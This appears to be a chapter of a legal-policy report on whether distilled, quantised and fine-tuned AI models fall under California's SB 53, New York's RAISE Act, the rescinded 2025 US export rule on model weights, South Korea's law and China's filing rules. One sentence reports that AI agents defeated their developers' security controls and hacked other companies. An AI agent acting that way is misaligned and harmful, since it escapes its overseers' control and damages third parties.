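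The definition of a frontier developer could exclude Airbnb, a point Curl does not discuss, because the *person* must have used enough compute to meet the threshold and Airbnb would have used very little. The better reading is that compute used by earlier developers counts toward a model's total but not toward the total of a company that fine-tunes it. One could argue instead that the definition refers back to the specifications for a frontier model, which include the original training run, so anyone who fine-tunes the model has in effect "used" the first developer's compute. But the condition would then have no purpose, because everyone who trained a frontier model would meet it automatically.

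This reading protects Airbnb but leaves some models without a responsible developer. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and another uses 10^24 FLOP to fine-tune it and remove its refusals. The result is a frontier model, but the second company is not a frontier developer, and the first company's duties concern its own models. SB 1047 was meant to make the first company responsible for such a version. A similar gap arises if one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^25, because the model's total compute exceeds the 10^26 threshold but neither company has used that much. This gap could remain even if both companies belonged to the same group, because the Act combines affiliates' revenues but does not expressly combine their compute.

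Curl proposes counting compute cumulatively but limiting the term "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. This would cover Google and exclude Airbnb. It is less clear whether it would cover a company such as Cursor, which sells a coding tool and could build it on an open-weight model.

### The four example models

| Model | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | Basis for the SB 53 answer |
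|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Covered model | Frontier model | Text |
| Quantised Copy, made by Teacher's developer | Probably a derivative | Frontier model; new report only if "substantially modified" | Inference |
| Quantised Copy, made by another company | Probably a derivative; Teacher's developer answers for it | Frontier model, but making it does not make the company a frontier developer | Inference |
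| Student | Neither | Not a frontier model | Inference: Teacher's training does not count |
| Modified Open Model | Neither, because its base is too small | Not a frontier model | Text for the base's compute, inference for Teacher's |

Quantised Copy is a frontier model because its developer modified Teacher, so its compute total includes the compute used to train Teacher. It is less clear whether it needs its own transparency report, since the Act does not define "substantially modified". Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide this, and a developer could reasonably conclude that rounding the weights is not a substantial modification. Publishing the weights might not count either, because it changes who can use the model without altering it. Such a release could require a new assessment under the EU's Code of Practice.

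Training Modified Open Model's base took about a sixteenth of the threshold compute, so the model falls below the threshold even if the company that fine-tuned it must count the base's compute. The result would change only if a rule also counted Teacher's training compute because Teacher generated the fine-tuning text.

### The annual review

By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but it cannot change them itself. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but the legislature replaced that power with the department's report. Counting a teacher model's compute toward a distilled model's total would therefore probably require a new law, unless a court read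 the current one more broadly.

The department must prefer simple definitions that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. Counting a closed teacher's compute does badly on all of these criteria. But the department must also keep the definition suited to models "at the frontier", and a student that matched the best models would show that the definition was out of date. The department may also face pressure to raise the threshold. Crowell & Moring's *California's Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* cites a forecast of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A higher threshold would exempt some of their developers, but distilled models would fall even further below it.

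The California Department of Technology collected public comments on the definitions until the end of May 2026. The state's register of official reports showed no filing in August (California Agency Reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*), and the department appears to have published no recommendations by early December. Its choices will also matter in New York, which has adopted California's definition. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) counts the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

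Newsom has started a separate revision of the state's AI safety laws. In September, after AI agents had defeated their developers' security controls and hacked other companies, his *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requested recommendations on independent audits, a "kill switch" for frontier models and a broader definition of critical safety incidents. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. The order did not ask for a new definition of a frontier model.

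*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the resulting proposals, which include baseline standards for "all AI companies" and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. If the legislature applied the standards to literally all AI companies, Student's developer would have to meet them in California regardless of compute. The shutdown power would be harder to extend to derived models, because switching Teacher off would not stop a Student running on another company's computers.

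## New York's clause on distilled models, its removal, and similar clauses elsewhere

New York now uses California's definition of a frontier model, but its original law explicitly mentioned distillation. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December. In March 2026 she signed an amendment that replaced the entire text and left out the distillation clause. No other US state appears to have enacted such a clause, so New York's wording is the best guide to how one might work.

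### The two-part definition

The text that Hochul signed in December, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a frontier model as either of the following:

- a model trained using more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost above $100 million
- a model produced "by applying knowledge distillation" to a model of the first kind, at a compute cost above $5 million.

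Compute cost meant the price of computing for a model's "final training run", at average published US cloud prices when training began. A developer with cheap electricity or its own data centres could not claim a lower figure. At Heim and Koessler's price, Teacher cost $168 million and met the first part of the definition. A model trained with just over 10^26 FLOP would have cost about $70 million and not met it. At that price the effective threshold was about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and it would have risen as computing got cheaper. If prices halved, a new model with Teacher's compute would cost $84 million and fall outside the law, along with every model distilled from it.

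Under the distillation clause, nobody had to work out how much of the teacher's compute to count toward the student, which is a difficult question under EU and Californian law. Officials needed to know whether the teacher qualified, whether the student's developer had distilled it, and what the student cost.

### What counted as distillation

The Act defined knowledge distillation as "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller model "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

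Supervised learning means training a model on examples paired with the right answers. This includes training on Teacher's text or its soft labels, but not reinforcement learning. A developer could therefore have had Teacher grade Student's answers, and trained Student on the grades, without this counting as distillation in the legal sense.

The reference to a model's output mattered because the technical term alone might have been too narrow. As Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Google researchers developed "knowledge distillation" in 2015 for image and speech recognition models, but developers now commonly use distillation to create synthetic training data. Under New York's definition, a company that bought Teacher's text could not have argued that it was doing something other than distillation. But the Act set no minimum amount of output. A company that collected text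 from the web might unknowingly pick up a few million tokens written by Teacher, and on a literal reading it would have used the output of a larger model.

The student had to be smaller than the teacher, though the Act did not specify how to measure size. The number of parameters is the obvious measure, but a mixture-of-experts model has both a total number and a number used for each token. The condition also excluded some powerful students. If a rival used Teacher's text to train a model with 500 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, training would take 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP and cost about $32 million. That model would meet neither part of the definition, although it would probably come closer to Teacher's abilities than Student does.

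The words "similar or equivalent capabilities" added a capability test to a law that otherwise relied on compute and cost. The legislature did not name a benchmark, say how close the results had to be, or explain how to treat a student that matched its teacher at mathematics but not at biology. The developer would have had to decide for itself whether the student qualified before release, when the main duties applied. A developer that wanted to avoid those duties could have pointed to any benchmark on which its student did noticeably worse.

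The clause also covered only models distilled directly from a teacher that met the first part of the definition. Suppose a company distils Teacher into a model with 40 billion parameters, then uses that model to train Student. The intermediate model did not take 10^26 operations to train, so Student would not be a frontier model, whatever it cost. The state could have argued that Student still learned indirectly from Teacher's output, but the more natural reading is that the company applied distillation to the intermediate model. The same intermediate step lowers Student's total in the EU. The limit did spare officials from tracing a model's ancestry through several companies.

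### Would the clause have caught start-ups?

The original Act imposed duties only on a "large developer", which had to have trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total compute costs on training frontier models. Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to write and publish a safety protocol. It could not deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

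Some critics overlooked the spending test for developers. In *New York's RAISE Act*, Eden describes a "knowledge distillation trap" for a start-up with $30 million in capital that had spent $5 million on distillation. The start-up would have had no duties, because they applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on frontier models. Its distilled model would not have counted as a frontier model either, because the distillation had to cost more than $5 million. Eden also gives $500 million in annual revenue as the test for large developers, but that test comes from the later amendment, and the start-up would fall far short of it too.

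The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, had already called the bill an "eviction notice" for New York's AI start-ups, according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*. The blogger thezvi, in *RTFB*, replied that none of the 9,000 start-ups in question would have to do anything. This is true of any company that had not spent $100 million on frontier models. A company that only distilled models would have needed to make about twenty, at just over $5 million each, to reach that threshold.

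The $5 million floor did little for start-ups either. In the first version of the bill, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) as introduced in March, a model distilled from a frontier model also counted as one, whatever it cost. The $5 million figure was instead part of the test for large developers, which also required $100 million in total spending. The later version kept the $100 million requirement, so start-ups were exempt under both. Moving the figure mainly helped large developers, which would otherwise have needed a safety protocol for every cheap model they distilled from a frontier model. But the floor also exempted most cheap distilled models, however capable they were.

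The clause would therefore have applied mainly to expensive distilled models made by companies that already trained frontier models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) notes that the clause extended the law to smaller models, while the cost test narrowed the range of developers covered. Few or no such models may have existed in mid-2025. When thezvi put the question to o3-pro, an OpenAI model, the answer was that probably no distilled models had cost over $5 million, with Anthropic's Claude Haiku as a possible exception. This was a chatbot's guess, but no better count seems to exist.

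Lapowsky, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, reports that the clause was instead aimed at companies such as DeepSeek. After Hochul proposed removing the clause, one source told Lapowsky, "They just let China off the hook." The source overestimated the clause, because DeepSeek would have had duties only if it had spent more than $100 million on models that counted as frontier models. Its spending on other models didn't count. Eden adds that New York has no practical way to enforce the law against a Chinese developer with no presence in the United States.

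The clause also broadened another duty of Teacher's developer. The developer's safety protocol had to describe how it tested whether Teacher could "be used to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. Under the clause, some distilled models were frontier models, so the developer would have had to consider what other companies might distil from Teacher, even companies too small to have duties of their own.

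### Why the clause disappeared

In December 2025 Hochul returned the bill with its text crossed out and a near-copy of California's SB 53 in its place, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The legislature agreed to most of her changes. The negotiators used the Californian law as their base and added a handful of stronger provisions, City & State (2025) reported. The amendment was introduced in January 2026 and passed its second chamber on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

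Hochul gave a general reason for the changes in her approval memo, objecting that the bill would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) reproduces a passage that mentions standardised criteria for developers' safety frameworks but not distillation. None of the ten legislative findings that open the amendment mentions distilled models (New York State Senate, 2026).

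Lobbying may have played a part. Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the law, told the San Francisco Public Press that he felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the negotiations, but he was describing the revisions as a whole. The clause most likely disappeared because SB 53 had nothing like it, not because anyone decided that distilled models were safe or that the clause would not work. The complaint about specificity would have been a fair criticism of the phrase "similar or equivalent capabilities", but Hochul did not make it.

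The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original was due to take effect 90 days after signature, on about 19 March 2026, eight days before Hochul signed the amendment. There is no sign that the state tried to apply the distillation clause in those eight days.

### What the amended law covers

The amendment removed both dollar tests and adopted California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word, with the same consequences for derived models. New York courts could read the definition differently, but it is harder to argue that the definition covers distillation because the legislature repealed a clause that expressly covered it.

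The table uses Heim and Koessler's price to compare the two versions.

| Model | Compute cost | Law signed in December 2025 | Law as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | $168 million | Frontier model | Frontier model |
| Quantised Copy | Teacher's | Frontier model, because the weights are Teacher's | Frontier model; new report only if "substantially modified" |
| Student, trained on Teacher's text | $630,000 | Not a frontier model | Not a frontier model |
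| Student, trained on soft labels | $630,000, or $9 million with Teacher's forward passes | Frontier model only if those passes count and the capabilities are similar | Not a frontier model |
| Modified Open Model | About $1,200 for the fine-tuning | Not a frontier model | Not a frontier model |

Under the original law, Student trained on text was far below the $5 million floor. Adding the cost of Teacher's writing would bring its cost to only about $1.2 million. This result does not depend much on the assumed cloud price, because Student's training takes about 506,000 hours on a single H100 chip and would cost $5 million only at almost $10 an hour.

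With soft labels, the answer depended on the words "final training run". If Teacher generated its probabilities while Student trained, the state could argue that Teacher's passes were part of the run. That argument would be much weaker if the developer had calculated and stored the probabilities months earlier, even though the computation and the resulting model would be the same. The bill introduced in March 2025 would have avoided this problem because it had no floor. Student would have been a frontier model either way, provided its capabilities were similar to Teacher's.

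The amendment also dropped the duty to test whether a model could help create another frontier model, along with the ban on deploying unreasonably dangerous models. Large frontier developers must still publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, but the required topics do not include what others might distil from their models. But every frontier developer now has some duties, as in California, and must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

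Incident reports could be difficult to write when someone else has changed the model. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) notes that, according to Hochul's memo, large developers may describe the limits of what they know about incidents involving models modified by unaffiliated third parties. The amended article's reporting section doesn't include this provision, though elsewhere the law lets a large developer argue that another person was responsible for any harm.

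A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can write regulations, which is more power than California gave its Department of Technology. The office probably could not use regulations to bring Student back under the law. A regulation can fill in details such as when a model is "substantially modified", but adding distilled models below 10^26 operations would contradict the statute's definition. In its annual reports, which begin in January 2028, the office can recommend that the legislature change the law.

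### Summaries that describe the old law

Many descriptions of the RAISE Act are of a text that is no longer law. A 2025 summary in the National Law Review, accurate when written and still online, sets out the two-part definition with the distillation clause. Another summary there gives the new effective date of 1 January 2027 alongside the old duties of "large developers". Eden's analysis combines the new revenue test and penalties with the old distillation clause.

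Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* correctly reports that the amendment removed the distillation clause, but it bases its description of the original law on the March 2025 bill. It therefore wrongly says that the signed law included annual independent audits and whistleblower protections, both of which the legislature had deleted before passing it. The quickest way to tell the old text from the new is by their vocabulary. The old text uses "critical harm", "large developer" and "knowledge distillation", while the new text uses "catastrophic risk", "large frontier developer" and "foundation model".

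### Other states, Congress and South Korea

Illinois followed California's approach. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state with a comprehensive frontier AI law and the first to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. American Legal Blogger reports that the law applies to developers that train a frontier model using more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for those with revenue above $500 million. The law appears to have no distillation clause, in which case an auditor will examine Teacher's developer but need not examine Student.

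In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's definition of a frontier model largely matched those of the three states. The draft would also have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development, which could have suspended all three states' laws. The sponsors developed part of the same project into the FRONTIER Act and introduced it on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office.

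The *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, does not mention distillation in its definitions. It uses California's formula, except that it counts compute for any "other substantial modification" of a preceding model, where California counts compute for "other material modifications". It defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model "is deployed", such as releasing its weights or enabling a new fine-tuning capability, that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

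This definition would settle a question that California left open, since publishing the weights of Quantised Copy could count as a substantial modification even though it changes nothing in the model. But the definition fits the compute rule badly, because releasing weights takes no training compute, while pruning and retraining a model takes a great deal and is not a change in deployment. The bill would require the Commerce Department to issue regulations within 180 days on what counts as a substantial modification, which might resolve this. The department could also raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it, so it could not use that power to cover Student. Other federal bills, covered in a later chapter, would instead punish companies that distil a model without its developer's consent.

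South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, imposes safety duties based on the cumulative compute used to train an AI system. The government set the threshold by decree at 10^26 operations. Companies responsible for systems above that threshold must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and be ready to respond to safety incidents. The Act does not mention distillation, so it is unclear, as in the EU, what counts towards a distilled model's cumulative compute. This matters less for Student because, as in California, it stays below 10^26 unless Teacher's own training counts. Quantised Copy is more likely to be covered because it has Teacher's weights.

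## Derived model weights under the 2025 US export rule

An export control regulates where a model may go, whereas the laws covered so far regulate what developers do with their models. The United States has written only one export control for AI model weights. In some cases, that rule counted the compute used to train a teacher model towards the student model's total, which no law in the earlier chapters clearly does. The federal government issued the rule in January 2025, announced four months later that it would not enforce it, and formally removed it in November 2026.

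### From reporting to licensing

The first federal compute threshold was in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about the training, how they protected the model's weights and how it had performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. The order did not address models made from other models, so it was unclear whether Teacher's compute counted towards Student's. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

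A week earlier, the Commerce Department had used the same figure to control exports in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The bureau licenses sensitive US exports and gives each type of controlled item a category number. It created category 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. A company needed a licence to send these weights out of the United States, move them between foreign countries, or transfer them to a new user within a foreign country. Whoever sent the weights needed the licence, even if another company had trained the model.

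The bureau gave two main reasons for controlling weights. Someone who has them can more easily remove a model's safeguards, and because the file is easy to copy, a single leak may be impossible to reverse. The bureau set the threshold at 10^26 training operations because models trained with less compute were already on servers around the world. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) estimates that this was about twice the compute used to train the most advanced models of the time, so the control affected only future models.

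Licence applications had a presumption of approval for 18 favoured destinations, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, and a presumption of denial for everywhere else. A company headquartered in the United States or a favoured destination could also store weights without a licence in most other countries if the data centre met security standards, but not in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

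The Bureau of Industry and Security placed no new restrictions on using a model through an app or a programming interface. The rule therefore did not stop a foreign company that could not obtain Teacher's weights from buying Teacher's answers and training Student on them. Whether Student needed its own licence depended on what counted as an operation.

### When a teacher's training counts

In a technical note to the new category, the Bureau of Industry and Security defined operations as those used in pre-training and "any subsequent training", including fine-tuning. It calculated them in the usual way, at six operations per parameter per token, and left out the "collection and curation" of training data. On its own, the note would lead a reader to conclude that Teacher's compute does not count towards Student's. The bureau's introduction to the rule adds nothing on this point, and neither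 do the summaries from Perkins Coie and ArentFox Schiff (*The Parting Blow*).

The next technical note, however, applies when more than 10% of a model's training operations use unpublished data that a single other model generated. The developer must then add the operations used to generate that data to the model's training total. If the generating model's weights are closed, the developer must also add every operation used to train that model.

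Teacher generated 1 trillion of Student's 15 trillion tokens, or 6.7%, so Student's total remains 9 × 10^23 and its weights need no licence under 4E091. If Teacher had generated 2 trillion, Student's total would be 2.4 × 10^26, and exporting its weights would require the same licence as exporting Teacher's.

Soft labels probably count too. If Teacher supplies its probabilities for all 15 trillion tokens, every training operation uses data that Teacher generated, even if people wrote the underlying text. Student's total is then about 2.5 × 10^26 operations. The bureau did not mention soft labels, so a developer could argue that it meant only synthetic text. That argument is weaker here than in the EU, because "data" is a broad word and the Commission wrote specifically about synthetic data.

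The bureau anticipated several ways around the rule:

- Different versions of a teacher count as one model, so a developer cannot divide the work among them to keep each below 10%.
- If several closed models together generate more than 10% of the data, the developer counts the training of whichever used the most compute. (One could read the 10% as applying to each model separately, but that would make the rule easy to avoid.)
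- Compute carries through a chain. If Teacher trains an intermediate model that then trains Student, Teacher's operations still count towards Student's total, but only once.

The last of these closes the gap that intermediate teachers leave in the EU guidelines and left in New York's original law.

A developer could also avoid counting Teacher's compute by publishing the synthetic data, since the note covers only unpublished data, or by diluting it with ordinary text. If Teacher generated 1.6 trillion of Student's 15 trillion training tokens, or 10.7%, adding 1.1 trillion tokens of ordinary text would lower the share to 9.9%. Student's own training would take 7% more compute, but its legal total would fall from 2.4 × 10^26 to 9.7 × 10^23. The bureau did not explain why it chose 10%, and any fixed percentage with such large consequences would give developers a reason to make this kind of adjustment.

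The test was also hard for outsiders to apply. As in the EU, a company that bought Teacher's text would usually not know how much compute was used to train Teacher. The bureau warned cloud companies to ask questions if a customer from outside the favoured destinations wanted to train a 4E091 model, because the customer might take the weights abroad. A cloud company can measure a training run, but Student's would occupy only 1,000 chips for three weeks, which would not suggest a controlled model unless the company knew where the training data came from.

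Even a perfectly applied test would have done little to stop foreign companies from distilling American models. A company in Beijing that trained Student there and kept it for its own use would export nothing. It could also publish Student's weights, which would exempt them from the control. Export sanctions against companies accused of such distillation, covered in a later chapter, are a more direct response.

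### A threshold that moves with the best open model

Published weights were exempt regardless of how much compute was used to train them. The Bureau of Industry and Security knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and judged that the benefits of open models to researchers and small companies outweighed their risks for the time being. Teacher's developer would therefore need a licence to sell the weights to a bank in Brazil, but could publish them for anyone to download without one.

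The exemption for open models also affected closed ones, for the same reason as the security exemption in the EU's Code of Practice: weights weaker than those of an open model are hardly worth stealing. The bureau turned this into a second threshold. It asked how many operations a developer would need, using the most efficient published methods, to match the best open model on a range of common benchmarks. Closed models trained with fewer operations were exempt. If N is that number, the threshold in force was

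max(10^26, N).

If a company publishes a model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match, Teacher, at 2.4 × 10^26, no longer needs a licence, and neither does Quantised Copy. If researchers later find a way to match the open model with half the compute, N remains at 3 × 10^26. The bureau specified that better algorithms should not lower N because it wanted exporters to have some certainty. Exporters could rely on official guidance to find N or ask the bureau to classify their model.

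A moving threshold means officials don't have to restrict models that have close substitutes online, and it needs no new legislation as the technology improves. However, it is based on availability, not danger. If the best open model could help someone build a weapon, the threshold would still rise and lift controls on closed models with the same ability. An average of common benchmarks could also hide differences between models, since a closed model might score below the best open one overall and still be much better at biology.

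The bureau's introduction describes the exemption as covering closed models "less powerful" than the best open one, but the rule itself compares training operations. This matters for distilled models because a student's total, when it includes the teacher's training, is always higher than the teacher's. If N were 2.45 × 10^26, Teacher could be exported without a licence. Student, trained on soft labels and with a total of 2.5 × 10^26, would still need one, although it is the weaker model. A direct comparison of capabilities would have avoided this result.

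### Closed models built on open ones

A company that builds on an open-weight model and keeps the result private has a closed model, but most of the compute used to train it went into weights that are already public. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore exempted such models unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the training operations "defined in Note 2", whichever was higher. The bureau's introduction gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, apparently by mistake, but the figure in the regulation takes precedence.

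The two law firms agree that the higher limit governs, but they disagree about what the 25% is a share of. ArentFox Schiff takes it as a share of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model, while Perkins Coie takes it as a share of the total training operations. The confusion is understandable because category 4E091 has two notes numbered 2, a technical note that defines operations and another note that contains the moving threshold.

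ArentFox Schiff's reading is nearly right. The bureau kept "Technical Notes" and "Notes" in separate lists, and its introduction uses "Note 2" for the moving threshold. The numbers also fit, since 2.5 × 10^25 is exactly a quarter of 10^26. Taken together, the two limits allow additional training of up to a quarter of whichever threshold is in force:

¼ × max(10^26, N).

Perkins Coie's version needs correcting because N is the compute that the most efficient published methods would require, which may be less than the developer of the best open model used. Suppose the developer used 4 × 10^26 operations, but the most efficient methods would require only 2 × 10^26. Another company then trains the model further with 8 × 10^25 operations and keeps the result private. The limit is a quarter of N, or 5 × 10^25, so the new model needs a licence. It would not need one under Perkins Coie's reading,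 because the added training is only 17% of the total compute.

A simpler case is an open base model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations at a time when N is below 10^26. If a company adds 2 × 10^25, the total passes 10^26, but the model is exempt because the addition is within the limit. If the company adds 3 × 10^25, the addition exceeds the limit and the model falls under 4E091. The exemption makes no difference for a base trained with less than 7.5 × 10^25 operations, because additional training within the limit could not bring the total up to 10^26. Modified Open Model, at 6.3 × 10^24, is far below the threshold.

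The exemption is harder to apply when the additional training uses a closed teacher's output. Suppose the company behind Modified Open Model had fine-tuned it on 2 trillion tokens of Teacher's text instead of 4 billion. That text would account for 12% of all the operations behind the model, so Teacher's training would count and the total would reach 2.5 × 10^26. The fine-tuning alone would take only 8.4 × 10^23 operations, well within the limit for models built on open ones. But the limit applies to additional "operations", the same defined term, which read literally includes Teacher's training. The literal reading is probably right, since otherwise the company could easily distil a closed model without the result being controlled. However, that reading is hard to reconcile with the bureau's stated wish to leave ordinary fine-tuning of open models alone.

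### Copies held abroad

US export law also covers some goods made in other countries with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security extended this principle, known as the foreign direct product rule, to model weights. A model that met the 4E091 threshold needed a US licence even if a foreign company had trained it abroad, provided the company had used advanced chips subject to US export controls.

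Suppose Teacher's developer is a Japanese company that trained it in Japan on Nvidia chips. The company needs a US licence to send the weights to a customer in Brazil. If it then makes Quantised Copy in less than half an hour, on a chip that contains no American technology, it still needs a licence to send the copy. In a note to the rule, the bureau included weights that someone has "further trained or modified" through fine-tuning, quantisation or other techniques, and it explains in the rule's introduction that the requirement applies even if this later step uses uncontrolled equipment. "Other techniques" presumably includes pruning and merging.

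The note mentions only foreign-made models. The same result very probably applied to a copy of an American Teacher, because rounding the weights does not reduce the 2.4 × 10^26 operations used to train them. It would also make little sense to control a copy of a Japanese model more strictly than a copy of an American one.

AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces in plain text the additional conditions that the bureau set for companies it approved to receive large numbers of chips for data centres abroad. Such a company could not train a 4E091 model outside the favoured destinations without permission. It could fine-tune one there if this took no more than 25% of the operations used to train "the original AI model". (This wording is further evidence against Perkins Coie's reading, because it shows how the bureau described a share of one model's compute.) The allowance for Teacher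 is 6 × 10^25 operations, enough to train Student more than sixty times. Yet the company could not train Student there even once on soft labels without permission, because Student would also be a 4E091 model.

One of the security conditions was stricter for compressed models. Data centres had to use a narrow, closely reviewed interface wherever data could flow out fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months. That threshold is about 51 kilobytes a second for Teacher's 800 gigabytes and about 13 kilobytes a second for Quantised Copy's 200 gigabytes.

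The table assumes that N is no higher than 10^26.

| Model | Operations counted | In category 4E091? |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 2.4 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Quantised Copy | 2.4 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Student, with 1 trillion tokens of Teacher's text | 9 × 10^23 | No |
| Student, with 2 trillion tokens of Teacher's text, unpublished | 2.4 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Student, with soft labels throughout | 2.5 × 10^26 | Yes, if soft labels count as generated data |
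| Modified Open Model | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |

### Rescission and the return to chips

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later, GAO, the audit agency of Congress, issued a decision that Senator Elizabeth Warren had requested. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the rule was still legally in effect and that the department should have submitted its non-enforcement policy to Congress first.

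The formal repeal took several attempts. The bureau sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinded the framework on 19 November and stated that the bureau had never enforced it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that category 4E091 has been removed, although some of the 2025 chip provisions remain. No other export rule on model weights appears to have followed by early December 2026.

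The bureau never enforced the rule, so nobody found out whether exporters could trace their training data well enough to apply the 10% test. The drafting is still useful to other regulators. It counted all of the teacher's training compute above a certain share of the data and none below, and it prevented double counting within a chain of models. This method is crude and doesn't try to solve the attribution problem that the European Commission's advisers had left open, but a developer who knows the teacher's compute can apply it with simple arithmetic.

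The November rule controls computing power instead of weights. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the bureau's measure of chip power. That is about 760 high-end chips, using Perkins Coie's conversion for the 2025 rule. At half their peak speed, 760 H100s would take about 20 years to train Teacher and four weeks to train Student. A Chinese company could therefore rent enough computing power abroad to train Student without triggering the new control, regardless of how much of the training data came from Teacher.

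## China: services built on base models already filed with the authorities

China's rules on generative AI apply to services that the public in mainland China can use. They have no compute threshold, unlike the US export rule, which depended on the compute used to produce a model's weights. How they treat a derived model depends largely on whether its base model is already filed with the authorities. A company that builds on a filed base may qualify for a lighter procedure. Otherwise, its service normally has to go through a full review, even if the company changed almost nothing in the model.

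### Who has to file

The basic rules are in the *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), usually called the Interim Measures in English. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued them with six other government bodies. Since 15 August 2023, the Measures have applied to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China.

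Research and internal use are exempt. Duan, Cai and Jin (段, 蔡 and 金, 2023) note in *平衡与发展*, a law firm's commentary, that the CAC added this exemption after public comments on its April draft. A company can therefore train Student in China, or let its own staff use it, without filing. The duties begin when it opens a service to the public.

Under Article 17, a service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities" needs a security assessment and an algorithm filing. The phrase is broad enough to cover most chatbots open to the public. Xie and Zhao (解 and 赵, 2023), in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, describe the assessment and filing as the core requirements for generative AI products. Article 17 does not distinguish between services that run their own model and services that use another provider's. CAC notices and local guidance later drew this distinction, which matters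 most for derived models.

### What a full filing involves

Chinese officials call the full procedure 备案 (*bei'an*), which means putting something on record. The Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, describes six steps:

1. The company contacts the provincial CAC office and obtains the form.
2. It prepares its documents according to the assessment criteria.
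3. It assesses its own model and sets up test accounts.
4. It submits the documents and accounts to the provincial office.
5. The provincial office reviews the documents and runs its own safety tests. A company that fails can revise its documents or its model and try again.
6. The national CAC carries out a second review and issues a filing number. If it rejects the service, the company has to start over.

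The documents include a safety assessment report, the service agreement, the privacy policy, the instructions for data annotators, a list of blocked keywords and the company's test questions. The company must also describe its training data. Some of the test accounts must work without the company's moderation rules so that officials can see the model's unfiltered answers.

Although the procedure is called filing, it is closer to licensing because the CAC can reject a service. In Beijing it takes two months on average, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), which credits the city's one-on-one guidance for applicants. Guangzhou's guide gives no timetable. At Beijing's average, filing Student would take more than twice as long as training it on 1,000 chips.

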